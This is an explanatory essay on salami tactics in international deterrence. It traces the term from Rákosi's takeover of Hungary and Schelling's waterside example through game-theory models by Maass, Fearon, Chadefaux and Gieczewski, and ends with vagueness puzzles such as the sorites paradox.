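# Salami tactics: how small steps defeat a committed threat

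## What are salami tactics?

Salami tactics are repeated small gains at a rival's expense, each too small to provoke the response that taking everything at once would. The side making the gains is called the challenger, and the side trying to deter it with a threat is the defender. The phrase comes from Hungarian party politics in the 1940s, and much of the theory comes from Cold War writing on deterrence. Analysts now apply the idea to China's patrols and construction in the South China Sea, Russia's moves in Georgia and Ukraine, and other disputes.

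In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1966) illustrates salami tactics with a parent who tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in. The parent lets it go because the child is not yet "in" the water. Next the child stands up, which gets no more of him wet. The parent is still thinking about this when the child begins to wade at the same depth. While the parent decides whether wading differs from standing, the child goes a little deeper and argues that he keeps going back and forth, so it all averages out. Before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

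At each step, the child can point to something that has stayed the same, because he compares himself with where he was a moment ago. A parent who accepts that comparison is following a per-step rule, which judges each step by its own size. A cumulative rule would judge the total change since a fixed starting point, here a dry child on the bank. By the end, the parent is as strong as ever and presumably still wants the child out of the water, but the rule against going in the water has, without any announcement, become a rule about how far from shore he can go.

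### Threats and thresholds

The parent's order, backed by punishment, is a deterrent threat, which aims to keep someone from starting something by making them fear what would follow. The one who deters sets the stage and then waits, as Schelling put it, and the other side has to make the first move. Nobody doubts that a country will fight for its own territory, but a threat to fight for somebody else's is harder to believe, because the country might prefer to let the matter drop when the time came.

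The remedy is commitment, which means promising to act in a stated way later and making the promise hard to abandon, so that others believe it. A general burns the bridge behind his own troops so that they cannot retreat. A government stakes its reputation on a public promise, or it lays a tripwire, a small force or device placed so that an advance must trigger a response. In each case the defender gives up an option that it might later have been tempted to take.

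A red line is the boundary whose crossing is said to trigger the threatened response. It has two thresholds that are easy to confuse: the declared threshold, where the defender says it will respond, and the operative threshold, where it would in fact respond. Schelling observed that no government is likely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. There is always "some threshold below which the commitment is just not operative", he wrote, and even that threshold is usually unclear. For the child, the declared threshold is the water's edge, but the operative one is somewhere past the ankles, and the parent may not know where until the child has gone beyond it. Wet feet fall in a gray area, which is conduct that the red line does not clearly cover. Most commitments have gray areas because their details are ambiguous.

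A challenger can use this room in two ways. It can send a probe, a small and deniable trespass, such as stopping a convoy or flying over a border, to learn whether the defender will respond. If the defender objects, the challenger calls the incident an accident or blames an overzealous officer, and withdraws without seeming to back down. If nobody objects, the challenger carries on and has a precedent. The probe has then become a slice, one step in a series of small gains.

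A slice is usually a fait accompli, a change that one side makes without the other's consent and that the other must then accept or try to undo. Once the child is standing in the water, if he ignores the parent's shouting, the parent has to wade in to get him out.

### The Hungarian salami

Reference works credit the phrase to Mátyás Rákosi, who led the Hungarian Communists after the Second World War. Barry Popik's *Salami Tactics*, an online word history, cites a dictionary of modern thought that dates his coinage to the late 1940s. The best-known statement comes from a lecture Rákosi gave on 29 February 1952, when he was firmly in control of the country. He was explaining to a party training course how the Communists had taken power, and the party's review printed the text in March. In the English version, *How we took over Hungary*, Rákosi (1952) wrote, "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'".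 The Hungarian is more impersonal, closer to "they called it that at the time". The translation in *Salami and Reparations*, a left-wing critique of the Hungarian party, is also impersonal: "In those days this was called 'salami tactics'". Rákosi therefore remembered the phrase as current in the 1940s, but in this passage he did not claim to have invented it.

The "work" was dismantling a party that had beaten his own. In the election of November 1945, the Independent Smallholders' Party took 57 per cent of the vote and the Communists 17, according to *Rákosi Mátyás Magyarországról 1947 végén* (Szabó, 2000), a Hungarian historian's edition of notes that Rákosi made at the end of 1947. The Communists still demanded the interior ministry and a deputy premiership and, with the Soviet army in the country, got both.

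In March 1946 the Hungarian Communists formed a Left Bloc with the Social Democrats, the National Peasant Party and the trade unions, brought a huge crowd of workers onto the streets of Budapest, and called on the Smallholders to purge their "reactionaries". The Smallholders expelled about twenty deputies (Rákosi counted 21, Szabó 20). More followed, one by one and in small groups.

Then the steps grew larger. Over the winter of 1946–47 the security services announced that they had uncovered a conspiracy against the republic. They implicated Béla Kovács, the Smallholders' general secretary, through confessions that Szabó describes as forced and false. Parliament had not lifted his immunity, so on 25 February 1947 the Soviet military authorities arrested him themselves and took him to the Soviet Union. Fifty deputies left the party during the affair. In May the Smallholder prime minister,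 Ferenc Nagy, resigned while on holiday in Switzerland rather than come home to face accusations of his own.

The Communists pressed for new elections while their opponents were in disarray. Before the vote, officials struck about a tenth of the electorate off the rolls, and Szabó attributes about 62,000 Communist votes to forged voting slips. The Smallholders fell to 15 per cent of the vote, and the Communists became the largest party with 22 per cent. In June 1948, the Communists absorbed the Social Democrats.

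Rákosi openly explained why the party had moved in small steps. Wherever it could, it made modest demands first, so that its opponents would have no cause to unite, and increased them later. It first asked for government control of the banks and only later for their nationalisation. The state took over industry in four or five stages over several years.

In the lecture, this account of rising demands is separate from the passage on the salami, which concerns the expulsions. The American magazine TIME combined the two when it reported the lecture in 1952, and said Rákosi defined the tactic as "demanding a little more each day, like cutting up a salami". That is a loose report of the passage on the expulsions, but it is closer to what the phrase now means. TIME also noted an exception to the gradual approach. The Communists took complete control of the secret police on the first day and refused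 to share it with their coalition partners, and this control then helped them carry out the rest of their takeover in small steps.

### From a party to a threat

Schelling applied the idea of slicing to an adversary's threat rather than to the adversary itself. Rákosi's party cut pieces off its opponent, and every expulsion left the Smallholders with fewer people to resist the next one. The child at the waterside wears away the parent's threat without reducing the parent's strength. Schelling discussed these tactics as a way to circumvent an adversary's commitments, and he described the challenger as pushing the commitment back or raising the threshold at which it takes effect. Small violations of a truce grow into larger ones, and no single violation seems grave enough to end the truce. Communist governments send "volunteers" into a trouble spot instead of regular troops, which does not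 quite trigger the other side's commitment but makes it look porous.

In both the Hungarian and the Cold War versions, the defender has a powerful response but needs a reason to use it. The Smallholders and their potential allies would have had to unite, and a Western government would have had to decide on war. People seldom make such big decisions over a small change. They sometimes do, though, and Schelling cautioned that salami tactics do not always work. He thought the Soviet Union had used them in Cuba for a long time before the missile crisis of 1962, apparently without realizing that American patience had a limit.

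For decades afterwards, writers mostly used the term without defining it. In *Salami Tactics* (2021), the political scientist Richard Maass defined the tactic as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. He gave it four features: rivalry, fait accompli, limited scope and the prospect of repetition.

Maass used "rivalry" to mean a sustained contest between the same parties, in which each counts the other's gain as its own loss. A longer patrol route or a new fence matters mainly because of what it may lead to between these opponents. He therefore excluded isolated episodes of expansion, such as China's recovery of Hong Kong and Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh. The principle is clear enough, but Nagorno-Karabakh is an odd example, given how long Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over it.

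Salami tactics rely on the fait accompli, which distinguishes them from coercion by ultimatum. A challenger that issues an ultimatum sets a demand, a penalty and a deadline, and the other side decides whether to comply. Schelling called this type of threat compellence. He thought it harder to manage than deterrence because the threatener has to say how much it wants and by when, and be ready to move first. A challenger using salami tactics takes a slice without demanding anything, for example by occupying a reef. The defender must then demand a withdrawal and decide how far, by when and under what penalty. Maass quotes two earlier scholars of crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, on this reversal: "The former defender is now the potential challenger".

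Applied strictly, this test excludes much of the original Hungarian case. The arrest of Kovács was a fait accompli, but in the purge of March 1946 the Smallholders expelled their own deputies because the Left Bloc demanded it, which was a concession under pressure. The looser sense of the term, a series of gains each too small to provoke the response that taking everything at once would, covers both events.

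Salami tactics differ from outright conquest in their limited scope. A conqueror tries to settle the matter at once and accepts the resulting war, whereas a challenger using salami tactics takes too little at each step to make reversing the loss worthwhile for the defender. Maass formally models how the defender weighs each loss against what reversing it would take. Whether a step is limited therefore depends on the defender's likely reaction, and its area is a poor guide. Maass counts Crimea as a slice, although it is a whole peninsula, because American leaders quickly ruled out fighting Russia over it in 2014.

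A single land seizure can still meet every condition so far. A state may take a disputed hill from an old rival, without asking and without starting a war, and want nothing more. Maass distinguishes salami tactics from such a seizure by the prospect of repetition. He treats salami tactics as a policy, not an outcome, so a first slice that fails still qualifies if the challenger hoped it would open the way to others. This criterion is hard to apply in practice because it depends on what the challenger expects, which a defender cannot see from the seizure itself.

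Partly for this reason, the label usually comes from the side that is losing ground, while the side gaining it describes its actions in other terms. American officials described their moves into Spanish Florida in the 1810s as self-defence, and Vladimir Putin at first called the unmarked soldiers in Crimea local self-defence groups. Rákosi is a rare winner who used the phrase about himself, and he did so when nobody was left to punish him for it.

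A challenger can use salami tactics without having planned the whole series of steps, although the accusation also tends to imply such a plan. Maass thinks that the overthrow of Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, surprised Putin, and that Putin would probably have preferred him to stay in office. On this view, Putin had wider ambitions and annexed Crimea when the opportunity arose, and the annexation still counts as one step in a series.

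The same doubt applies to eastern Europe in the 1940s. In *Dark Continent*, the historian Mark Mazower (1998) wrote that the path to Communist rule looked similar from country to country "in retrospect". A history-teaching site that reprints the passage takes him to mean that commentators later imposed the pattern on muddled and opportunistic events. For Hungary, there is some evidence that the pattern was planned. In the notes that Szabó published, Rákosi listed the party's tasks after its election defeat in 1945, including setting a course for cutting up the Smallholders. He wrote the notes about four years before the lecture, but still two years after the election. He was probably preparing for a meeting with Stalin, and he had good reason to present what had happened as what he had intended.

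## Why would a defender who would fight for the whole give up a slice?

A government that sends a fleet to retake one reef risks war about as much as if it were retaking a whole archipelago, but it has far less to gain. If the reef is worth less than the risk, it makes sense to let it go, and the same reasoning will apply to the next reef.

But a defender that would fight for the whole archipelago can foresee losing it one reef at a time. Several scholars have built formal models to work out whether this foresight helps. The answer depends a good deal on how small the challenger can make each step and on what each side knows about the other.

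### Maass's model

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass models the contest as two decisions. The challenger chooses whether to take a slice, and if it does, the defender chooses whether to let the slice go or retaliate. Retaliation may mean war, but also sanctions or a seizure somewhere else, and it may fail. Earlier models were mostly about demands and concessions, and many of them let the defender choose only between giving in and going to war.

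Each side has a starting position worth Q. Taking the slice costs the challenger c. The slice is worth i (for influence) to the challenger, and the defender loses the same amount. Both sides also look ahead. The challenger expects this success to bring it further gains of x_S, and the defender expects further losses of x_R. (S and R stand for "state" and "rival", Maass's names for the challenger and the defender.) These two figures can differ widely, since the defender does not know what the challenger wants. If the defender retaliates, it pays r and inflicts a punishment u. With probability v, the retaliation reverses the gain and so prevents the later losses as well. The game can end in three ways:

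| Outcome | Challenger's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger takes nothing | Q_S | Q_R |
| Challenger takes a slice, defender lets it go | Q_S − c + i + x_S | Q_R − i − x_R |
| Challenger takes a slice, defender retaliates | Q_S − c − u + (1 − v)(i + x_S) | Q_R − r − (1 − v)(i + x_R) |

The defender compares its payoffs in the last two rows. It lets the slice go if

Q_R − i − x_R > Q_R − r − (1 − v)(i + x_R)

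Q_R appears on both sides and drops out, and the rest simplifies to

r > v(i + x_R)

In other words, the defender gives up the slice when retaliating would cost more than the losses it could expect to prevent.

The challenger's decision depends on what it thinks the defender will do. If p is the probability that the defender lets the slice go, the challenger should advance when

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + x_S) > c + (1 − p)u

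The left side is the challenger's present and future gains, multiplied by the chance that it keeps them. The right side is the cost of the seizure plus the punishment the challenger can expect. If the challenger is sure it will get away with the seizure, p is 1 and the condition simplifies to i + x_S > c.

Together, the two sides' conditions put a floor and a ceiling on the slice. It must be worth more than c − x_S, or the challenger has no reason to take it, and less than r/v − x_R, or the defender will fight. There is room between the floor and the ceiling only if

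r > v(c + x_R − x_S)

Maass derives five conditions from this inequality. The tactic is most attractive when retaliation is burdensome for the defender (high r) and unlikely to reverse the gain (low v), when the slice is easy to take (low c), when the defender has little fear of further losses (low x_R), and when the challenger expects large further gains (high x_S). The last two conditions tend to conflict, so the challenger is in the best position when it has large plans that the defender does not suspect. The size of the slice no longer appears in the inequality because the challenger can choose it.

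The challenger has to estimate all these quantities, including the defender's fears. If it gets them wrong, the defender may fight over a slice that the challenger thought was safe to take.

A challenger may also advance when it fully expects punishment (p = 0), provided that (1 − v)(i + x_S) > c + u. The value it expects to keep after retaliation must exceed its combined losses from carrying out the seizure and being punished. The defender retaliates when r < v(i + x_R). Both conditions can hold at once if the defender can retaliate at little loss to itself but is unlikely to reverse the seizure by doing so.

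Suppose the slice is worth 10, and the challenger would lose 2 by seizing it but hopes to gain 20 more later. Under sanctions, the challenger would lose 15 and the defender 5, with a one-in-ten chance of reversing the gain. A defender who fears losing another 90 will impose them, because a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 is worth 10, which is more than the 5 it would lose. The challenger still seizes the slice, because it expects gains of 27 (nine-tenths of 30) and losses of 17. Maass uses this second case to explain why Russia annexed Crimea although it probably expected sanctions.

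A weakness of Maass's model is that retaliation helps the defender, including by preventing later losses, only if it reverses the challenger's gain. If v is zero, the defender never retaliates at any positive cost. Yet governments do impose sanctions when they have almost no hope of undoing a seizure, often for a reason the model leaves out, which is to discourage the next one.

### A worked example

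In a hypothetical example, the whole territory is worth 100 to the defender, and retaliation would do the defender harm equal to 30 and have a 60 per cent chance of success. If the challenger seizes everything at once, the defender fights, because the expected gain is 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is more than 30. If the challenger takes a slice worth 10 and the defender considers that slice alone, it does not fight, because the expected gain is only 0.6 × 10 = 6. The defender fights only when it expects to lose more than 30 / 0.6 = 50 in all.

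Now suppose the defender also considers future losses. It believes with probability q that the challenger wants everything that is left, and otherwise that the challenger will stop after this slice. At the first slice, it expects to lose a further 90q, so it fights if 0.6(10 + 90q) > 30, which requires q to be above 0.44. By the third slice, only 70 remains beyond the slice itself, so q must be above 0.57.

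| Slice | Still to lose, including this slice | Belief (q) needed to fight | Belief of a defender that starts at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | above 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 90 | above 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 80 | above 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 70 | above 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 60 | above 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 50 | no belief is enough | 0.85 |

At the sixth slice, only 50 is left to lose, so even a defender who is certain that the challenger wants everything gains nothing by fighting.

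The last column follows a defender that starts out 15 per cent sure that the challenger's aims are unlimited. Each new slice doubles the odds it gives to that possibility. But the certainty it needs to justify a war also rises with each slice, because less is left to defend. It never fights, since by the time it is 85 per cent sure, too little is left to justify a war. A defender that started at 30 per cent would fight over the third slice, when its belief reached 63 per cent.

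The evidence builds up this slowly only if some challengers with limited aims want two slices, or four. If they all stopped after one, a second slice would immediately reveal an unlimited challenger, and the defender would fight over it, since 0.6 × 90 = 54. An unlimited challenger therefore avoids a fight only while the defender can still mistake it for a limited one that is nearly satisfied.

The prospect of such a clear signal also makes the defender less willing to fight over the first slice, because it can wait and fight later. If it waits, it loses 10 for certain. If the challenger then comes back, the defender expects to lose another 66, made up of 30 from the fight and 36 from the 40% chance of losing the remaining 90. If it fights at once, it expects to lose 30 plus 40% of whatever the challenger wants. Waiting is therefore better unless q, the probability that the challenger will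 come back for the rest, is above 0.80. A defender with no second chance to fight would do so once q passed 0.44. A government that lets the first slice go "to see what they do next" may therefore be calculating correctly.

The example also assumes that each lost slice is lost permanently. If retaliating over the fifth slice could also recover the first four, with the same harm to the defender and the same chance of success, the stakes would grow with every slice. By the fifth, the defender would fight on the faintest suspicion. This is the cumulative rule from the waterside, and it applies only while the old losses can still be recovered. A challenger therefore has good reason to secure each slice quickly. Maass adds a psychological reason, which is that people are slow to accept a loss as normal, so the challenger benefits from securing its gain before the defender decides whether to retaliate.

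### Counting the later slices

The main reply is that a rational defender weighs everything that will follow from giving up a slice, not just the slice itself. Thucydides, in his history of the Peloponnesian War, has Pericles make this argument in a speech at Athens in 432 BC. Sparta had told the Athenians that they could avoid war by repealing a decree that barred the city of Megara from their markets. Pericles granted that the decree might seem trivial, but he warned that if the Athenians gave way, the Spartans would think they had done so out of fear and would make a larger demand.

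In Maass's notation, Pericles was arguing that x_R was large and that yielding would make it larger. A defender might also count what other rivals would learn from its retreat. Pericles's argument adds no new term to the inequality, and it justifies fighting when the values of the existing terms favor war. In the worked example, a defender who is certain of the challenger's aims will fight over any of the first five slices. If the defender becomes certain only at the sixth, the argument is still true but no longer justifies a war.

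However, Maass sets x_R from outside the model. A defender who thinks ahead must estimate how large the later slices will be, which depends on what the challenger expects the defender to tolerate. The political scientist James Fearon worked through this problem a quarter of a century before Maass, in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). He imagined two states that share a territory. In every period the challenger redraws the boundary, and the defender either accepts the new line or goes to war. A war eliminates one of them. The challenger's chance of winning depends on how much land it held before its latest grab, because it has not yet had time to turn the new land into military strength. If the defender accepts, the challenger will be stronger in the next period.

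Neither side is uncertain about anything in this game. The defender knows that the challenger will always take as much as it can, so it isn't misled by the hope that the challenger wants only a little. It also foresees every later slice exactly, so if foresight could stop salami tactics, it should do so here.

The defender still gives way. Fearon proved that war never breaks out in this game if the states can divide the land as finely as they like, the odds of winning change smoothly with how much land each side holds, and neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. Under these conditions, the challenger can always find a slice just small enough that the defender is indifferent between giving it up and fighting.

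The simplest case shows how. Let x be the challenger's share of the land, and let its chance of winning a war also be x. Let c₂ be the defender's cost of war, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that both states give to the next period compared with this one. If the defender fights now, it can expect (1 − x)/(1 − δ) − c₂, which is its chance of winning everything for good, less the cost of the war. If it accepts a new share x′, it enjoys 1 − x′ for one period and can still fight in the next, at slightly worse odds. Setting the two equal gives a slice of

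x′ − x = c₂(1 − δ)²

The challenger takes this amount in every period until the defender has nothing left.

Fearon compared this with a dispute over something that has no effect on military strength, where the challenger gains c₂(1 − δ) once and then stops. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that a war would cost the defender as much as one period's use of the entire territory. If land brings no power, the challenger takes a tenth of the territory at once and never asks for more. If land does bring power, the challenger takes one per cent each period. The defender's concern for the future therefore makes each slice a tenth the size of that single gain, so Pericles was right that such concern stiffens resistance. But the challenger keeps taking slices, and a defender that began with half the territory loses its entire share in fifty periods.

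The defender accepts this because it is no worse off than if it had fought. In both versions, its prospects at the outset are worth almost exactly as much as a war. In the slow version, it gets more of that value early, while it still holds most of its land, and less in the future, which it cares less about.

The slicing sometimes stops by itself. In the simplest case, a state with 30 per cent of the land has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war. But mountains or fortifications may give a small state a better chance than its share of the land. If the odds are only half as sensitive to land, and the other numbers stay the same, the slices shrink and the challenger's share settles at 70 per cent. The defender then has 30 per cent of the land and a 40 per cent chance of winning. The cost of war exactly offsets the difference, so the defender would rather fight than give up any more.

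When small changes in land shift the odds sharply, each slice makes the next one easier to take, and the side that is behind loses everything or nearly everything. Even the side that proposes the new boundaries can lose this way. If it starts out weak enough, it has to offer one concession after another to keep its opponent from attacking.

Fearon also identified cases in which the prospect of future losses does lead the defender to refuse. In one, the challenger cannot make its slices small enough. If the states are disputing whole islands, or land that nationalists on both sides regard as indivisible, there is a smallest possible concession. A defender that cares enough about the future will go to war rather than make that concession, however small it is. The challenger then leaves the boundary alone if it can live with the present division, but war follows if it would rather fight than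 accept that division forever.

The other circumstance is a sudden jump in military advantage. A slice that takes the challenger across a river or onto high ground, such as the Golan Heights, may greatly improve its chances in the next war. Both states might prefer a small transfer followed by restraint to war, but the challenger cannot commit to restraint once it holds the heights, so the defender may fight to keep them. Pericles' argument is therefore strongest when the next slice is itself decisive and weakest when the challenger can take a few metres at a time.

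### Impatient challengers and unknown aims

Fearon's peaceful slide also depends on the assumption that both states care equally about the future. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) drops that assumption in a two-period version of the game and finds that war can then break out, even though the states know everything about each other and can divide the land as finely as they like.

In this version, the defender is losing strength and wants land now because it will make the defender stronger later. A challenger that cares about the future can leave the defender some land and take more in the next period. A challenger that cares only about the present will not wait, so both sides want the same land immediately. If the odds of winning depend strongly enough on territory, no division satisfies both. On this account, an impatient challenger is bad at salami tactics, and the danger of war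 is greatest when it is rising against a patient state in decline.

Chadefaux acknowledged this would be hard to test, because nobody can directly observe how much a government values the future. He found that war disappears in a model where states can bargain over weapons and troop positions separately from land. A rising state can then reassure a declining one by giving up some of its strength, for example by pulling its troops back from the border. But a state that disarms to satisfy one neighbour becomes weaker against its other neighbours, so it may prefer to fight.

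In these games, the defender always knows what the challenger wants. In a 1996 article on appeasement, the political scientist Robert Powell addressed the harder case, in which the defender is unsure of the challenger's intentions. According to Maass, the article still lacks two things that salami tactics involve: a completed seizure that the defender may be unable to undo, and ways to retaliate short of war. Fearon describes a 1995 working paper in which Powell treated appeasement as a question of timing. The defender decides when to stop making concessions and fight, and the challenger decides when to stop making demands. Powell fixed the pace of the concessions in advance, so the challenger could not choose how small to make each step. Even when both sides had full information, the game had more than one equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour.

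### Would the challenger really ask for more each time?

The defender may not know the challenger's aims, and the challenger does not know the threshold at which the defender would actually fight. The economist Jean Tirole showed in 2016 that, under fairly general conditions, a challenger in this position should not start small and raise its demands each time the defender gives way. In *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, Gieczewski (2023) contrasts this result with the intuition behind Schelling's example of the child at the waterside, then asks under what conditions the challenger should escalate gradually.

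In a game-theory model of this problem, one side makes a demand in every period. If the defender accepts, the game continues. If it refuses, the relationship ends for good, in war or some other break. Only the defender knows how much it would give up before preferring a break.

Suppose this breaking point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. A demand of 50 has an even chance of acceptance, so its expected value is 25. That is the best the challenger can do in a single round. A demand of 60, for example, has only a 40 per cent chance, so its expected value is 24. If the defender accepts 50, the challenger learns that the breaking point is above 50. A demand of 60 would then have an 80 per cent chance of acceptance and an expected value of 48, so the challenger does better to repeat its demand of 50, which is sure to succeed.

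A challenger whose demand for 50 has been accepted has no new reason to demand 60. The defenders who would have refused 50 are already gone, and they would have refused 60 as well, so losing them does not change the tradeoff between gaining a little more and provoking those who remain. Tirole's challenger finds the best demand at the start and repeats it in every period, and the defender either refuses immediately or accepts forever.

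This conclusion is fragile. Gieczewski added a small shock in each period to how much the defender loses by giving in, such as a change in the domestic mood that the challenger cannot see before it acts. Suppose the defender's breaking point is somewhere between 50 and 100, and a shock can move it up or down by as much as 2. A demand of 48 is safe. A demand of 48.1 causes a break only if the breaking point is below 50.1 before the shock and the shock lowers it by more than 1.9. If both values are evenly distributed over their ranges, the chance of a break is about one in 40,000. If the challenger halves the extra demand, it halves its gain but cuts the risk to a quarter. A small enough push is therefore always worth making, and once the challenger has made it without a break, it can make another.

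The demands then rise until the defender breaks off relations. Gieczewski shows that this is certain to happen when the defender ignores the future, however small the shocks are. In slides for a talk on the paper, Gieczewski describes a common pattern in which the challenger makes one large demand at the start and then raises it very slowly. If defenders fall into two groups, one much more tolerant than the other, long periods of slowly rising demands can alternate with sudden jumps.

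A defender that thinks ahead can change this outcome by treating a slightly larger demand than it expected as a sign that much larger ones are coming, and breaking off at once. This is Pericles' argument again, and here the fear of that reaction can hold the challenger back. But Gieczewski finds that this protection disappears if the defender cannot observe exactly how far the challenger has departed from the expected demands, which is common when a challenger works through small, deniable steps. If the challenger can commit in advance to a schedule of demands, a defender at least as patient as the challenger has some chance of never reaching the breaking point, but few challengers in a territorial dispute could make such a commitment credible.

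Fearon's defender grows weaker with each concession until fighting is pointless. In Gieczewski's game, the defender keeps its full strength, and the challenger eventually pushes it into a break that neither side wanted. This outcome is closer to Schelling's account of the Soviet Union in Cuba.

The paper is a draft marked "preliminary and incomplete". Its results for a challenger that cannot bind itself rest on stronger assumptions, including that very large shocks are rare. Each demand in the game lasts only one period, which fits patrols, fishing restrictions or military flights better than the seizure of an island, which the challenger keeps unless somebody takes it back. Under some conditions, the main results still hold if the defender can respond with a step that risks war without making it certain.

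Gieczewski also considers what would slow the slicing. It helps if the challenger starts with a good idea of what the defender will tolerate, and if that tolerance changes little from day to day. If it does change, it helps if the challenger can see and understand the defender's domestic politics, because the challenger is tempted to push a little further when it doesn't know how the defender will react.

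## Why can the gaps in a commitment not be closed by better wording?

Schelling doubted that a defender could word a commitment to state exactly what it will and won't accept. Most commitments, he wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, are "ultimately ambiguous in detail". Governments sometimes leave the details open on purpose, but more often they cannot settle them even if they want to. A challenger that doesn't know how much the defender will tolerate then has a reason to keep pushing.

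### Quemoy

Schelling's example of deliberate ambiguity is Quemoy, a small island group within artillery range of the Chinese mainland. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists kept it after they lost the civil war and retreated to Formosa (Taiwan). In 1955 the US Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which authorised the president to use force to defend Formosa. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, cited this resolution as an example of making a threat believable by staking national honour on it. The US was less definite about Quemoy. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the US might or might not respond to an attack there, depending on whether it looked like part of an assault on Formosa or a prelude to one.

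Quemoy was hardly worth a war with China, but saying so would have invited an attack, and an unconditional promise would have made it easier for Chiang to draw the United States into a war. The condition avoided both problems, and it resembles the reasoning of a defender who asks what a slice will lead to. But it made the American response depend on a guess about Chinese intentions. Beijing could take Quemoy without an American response if it persuaded Washington that it would stop there. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling judged the commitment less persuasive for this reason.

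The United States also lost control of how ambiguous its commitment was. Chiang moved many of his best troops to Quemoy. They could not easily evacuate under fire, so if China attacked they would have to fight, and the Americans would probably have to help them. From 1958 Beijing kept up enough military pressure to make any American disengagement look like a retreat. By then, Dulles could not simply announce that Quemoy wasn't worth fighting over, because that would have cast doubt on commitments he still wanted others to believe.

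A firmer statement in 1955 might have avoided some of this, but no statement would cover drunken soldiers who wander over a border. Schelling argued that such cases remain unclear because it is impossible to define a commitment in exact detail, and pointed out that even the most carefully drafted statutes and contracts leave areas of doubt.

### One more soldier

Suppose a government promises to go to war if its neighbour invades. One soldier who strays across the border is not an invasion, and a hundred thousand soldiers are. The difficulty lies in between:

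1. One soldier crossing the border is not an invasion.
2. If one soldier is not an invasion, two are not.
3. If two soldiers are not an invasion, three are not.
4. The same goes for each further soldier, up to: if 99,999 are not an invasion, 100,000 are not.
5. Therefore, 100,000 soldiers crossing the border are not an invasion.

This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. In the ancient version, which later writers credited to Eubulides of Miletus, someone takes grains from a heap one at a time, and removing a single grain never seems to stop it from being a heap. Steps 2 to 4 all rely on the tolerance premise, that one small step never makes the difference. The premise looks true and the logic is simple, yet the conclusion is absurd. The child at the waterside relies on the same premise when he goes a little deeper and asks what has changed.

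Philosophers have three main accounts of what goes wrong. According to epistemicism, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, the tolerance premise is false. There is an exact number of soldiers at which a crossing becomes an invasion, say 4,117, but nobody can find out what it is. The way people use the word "invasion" fixes the number, but in a way too complicated to trace. Many philosophers doubt that such loose usage could fix so sharp a boundary.

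A defender could not tell exactly where a boundary like this lies. Williamson argues that people know which side of a boundary a case falls on only if the case is far enough from it to leave a margin for error. If the margin here is 500 soldiers, the defender cannot know that an invasion has begun until about 4,600 have crossed, so the challenger can exceed the boundary by almost 500 without the defender knowing. The defender can act earlier by estimating the chance that the boundary has been passed, but if it waits until it knows, it will respond late.

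Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, treats the meaning of "invasion" as unfinished. Someone could sharpen it by drawing the line at 500 soldiers, at 20,000 or anywhere in between, without misusing the word. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Every sharpening draws the line somewhere, so the tolerance premise is false, even though no particular soldier crosses the line on all of them.

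On this view, a defender's promise does not settle whether it must fight when 5,000 soldiers cross the border. The defender has to choose where to draw the line, as a judge does in a borderline case, and if it fights, nobody can fairly accuse it of misreading the promise. But a challenger that prefers to draw the line at 20,000 isn't misreading the promise either, and an ally who wants to stay out of the war will find that reading attractive.

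Degree theories allow a statement to be partly true. Suppose the truth of "this is an invasion" rises evenly from 0 with one soldier to 1 with 100,000. On a common way of calculating these degrees, each "if" statement in the series is about 0.99999 true, which explains why nobody objects to any of them. The shortfalls add up over 99,999 steps, so the conclusion is completely false.

This account suits a response that also comes in degrees. If a defender imposed sanctions in proportion to the total number of soldiers across the border, the challenger would gain nothing by sending them in ten groups instead of one. Going to war is harder to divide into degrees. A defender that resolves to fight once the statement is half true has drawn another exact line, at around the 50,000th soldier, who looks no different from the one before.

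On all three accounts, the tolerance premise is not strictly true, so a defender can reject the argument that no stopping point is justified. But the defender still has to find a stopping point that its opponent can also recognize.

### What exact wording leaves open

The government could promise to fight if more than 1,000 soldiers cross the border. That would prevent disputes about the meaning of "invasion", but two other gaps would remain. Schelling's examples of ambiguity include both.

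One reason is that the defender may be unable to establish the facts. It may have to count soldiers in a forest at night, some of them out of uniform. Schelling imagined an East German official who obstructs Western traffic on the autobahn to Berlin and says that he never got the word, or that his vehicle has broken down in the Western lane. Sometimes the excuse would be true. A more exact traffic rule would not help to identify those cases. That would take observers, inspections or some other source of evidence.

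The other gap appears when the crossing is clear but too small to be worth a response. Even if the defender can count the soldiers exactly, it has to decide whether to start a war over the 1,001st. Schelling compared this with people who guard their rights jealously but overlook a minor breach because going to court is expensive. Defining the threshold more precisely would not make retaliation less burdensome or the loss larger.

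A government still has one good reason to state an exact troop limit in public. Everyone can then see when it fails to act, which can make backing down more embarrassing. This helps only if the embarrassment is large compared with the harm of a war, and the government can easily excuse inaction when the limit is exceeded by one soldier.

The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes a case in which the problem remains even though the words and the facts are both clear. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from zero to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him. Each week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never go back down. Each move looks worthwhile, yet eventually he is in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to be at zero again. Quinn advised choosing a reasonable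 stopping point in advance and keeping to it, even though one more step would still look like a good bargain when the man reached that point.

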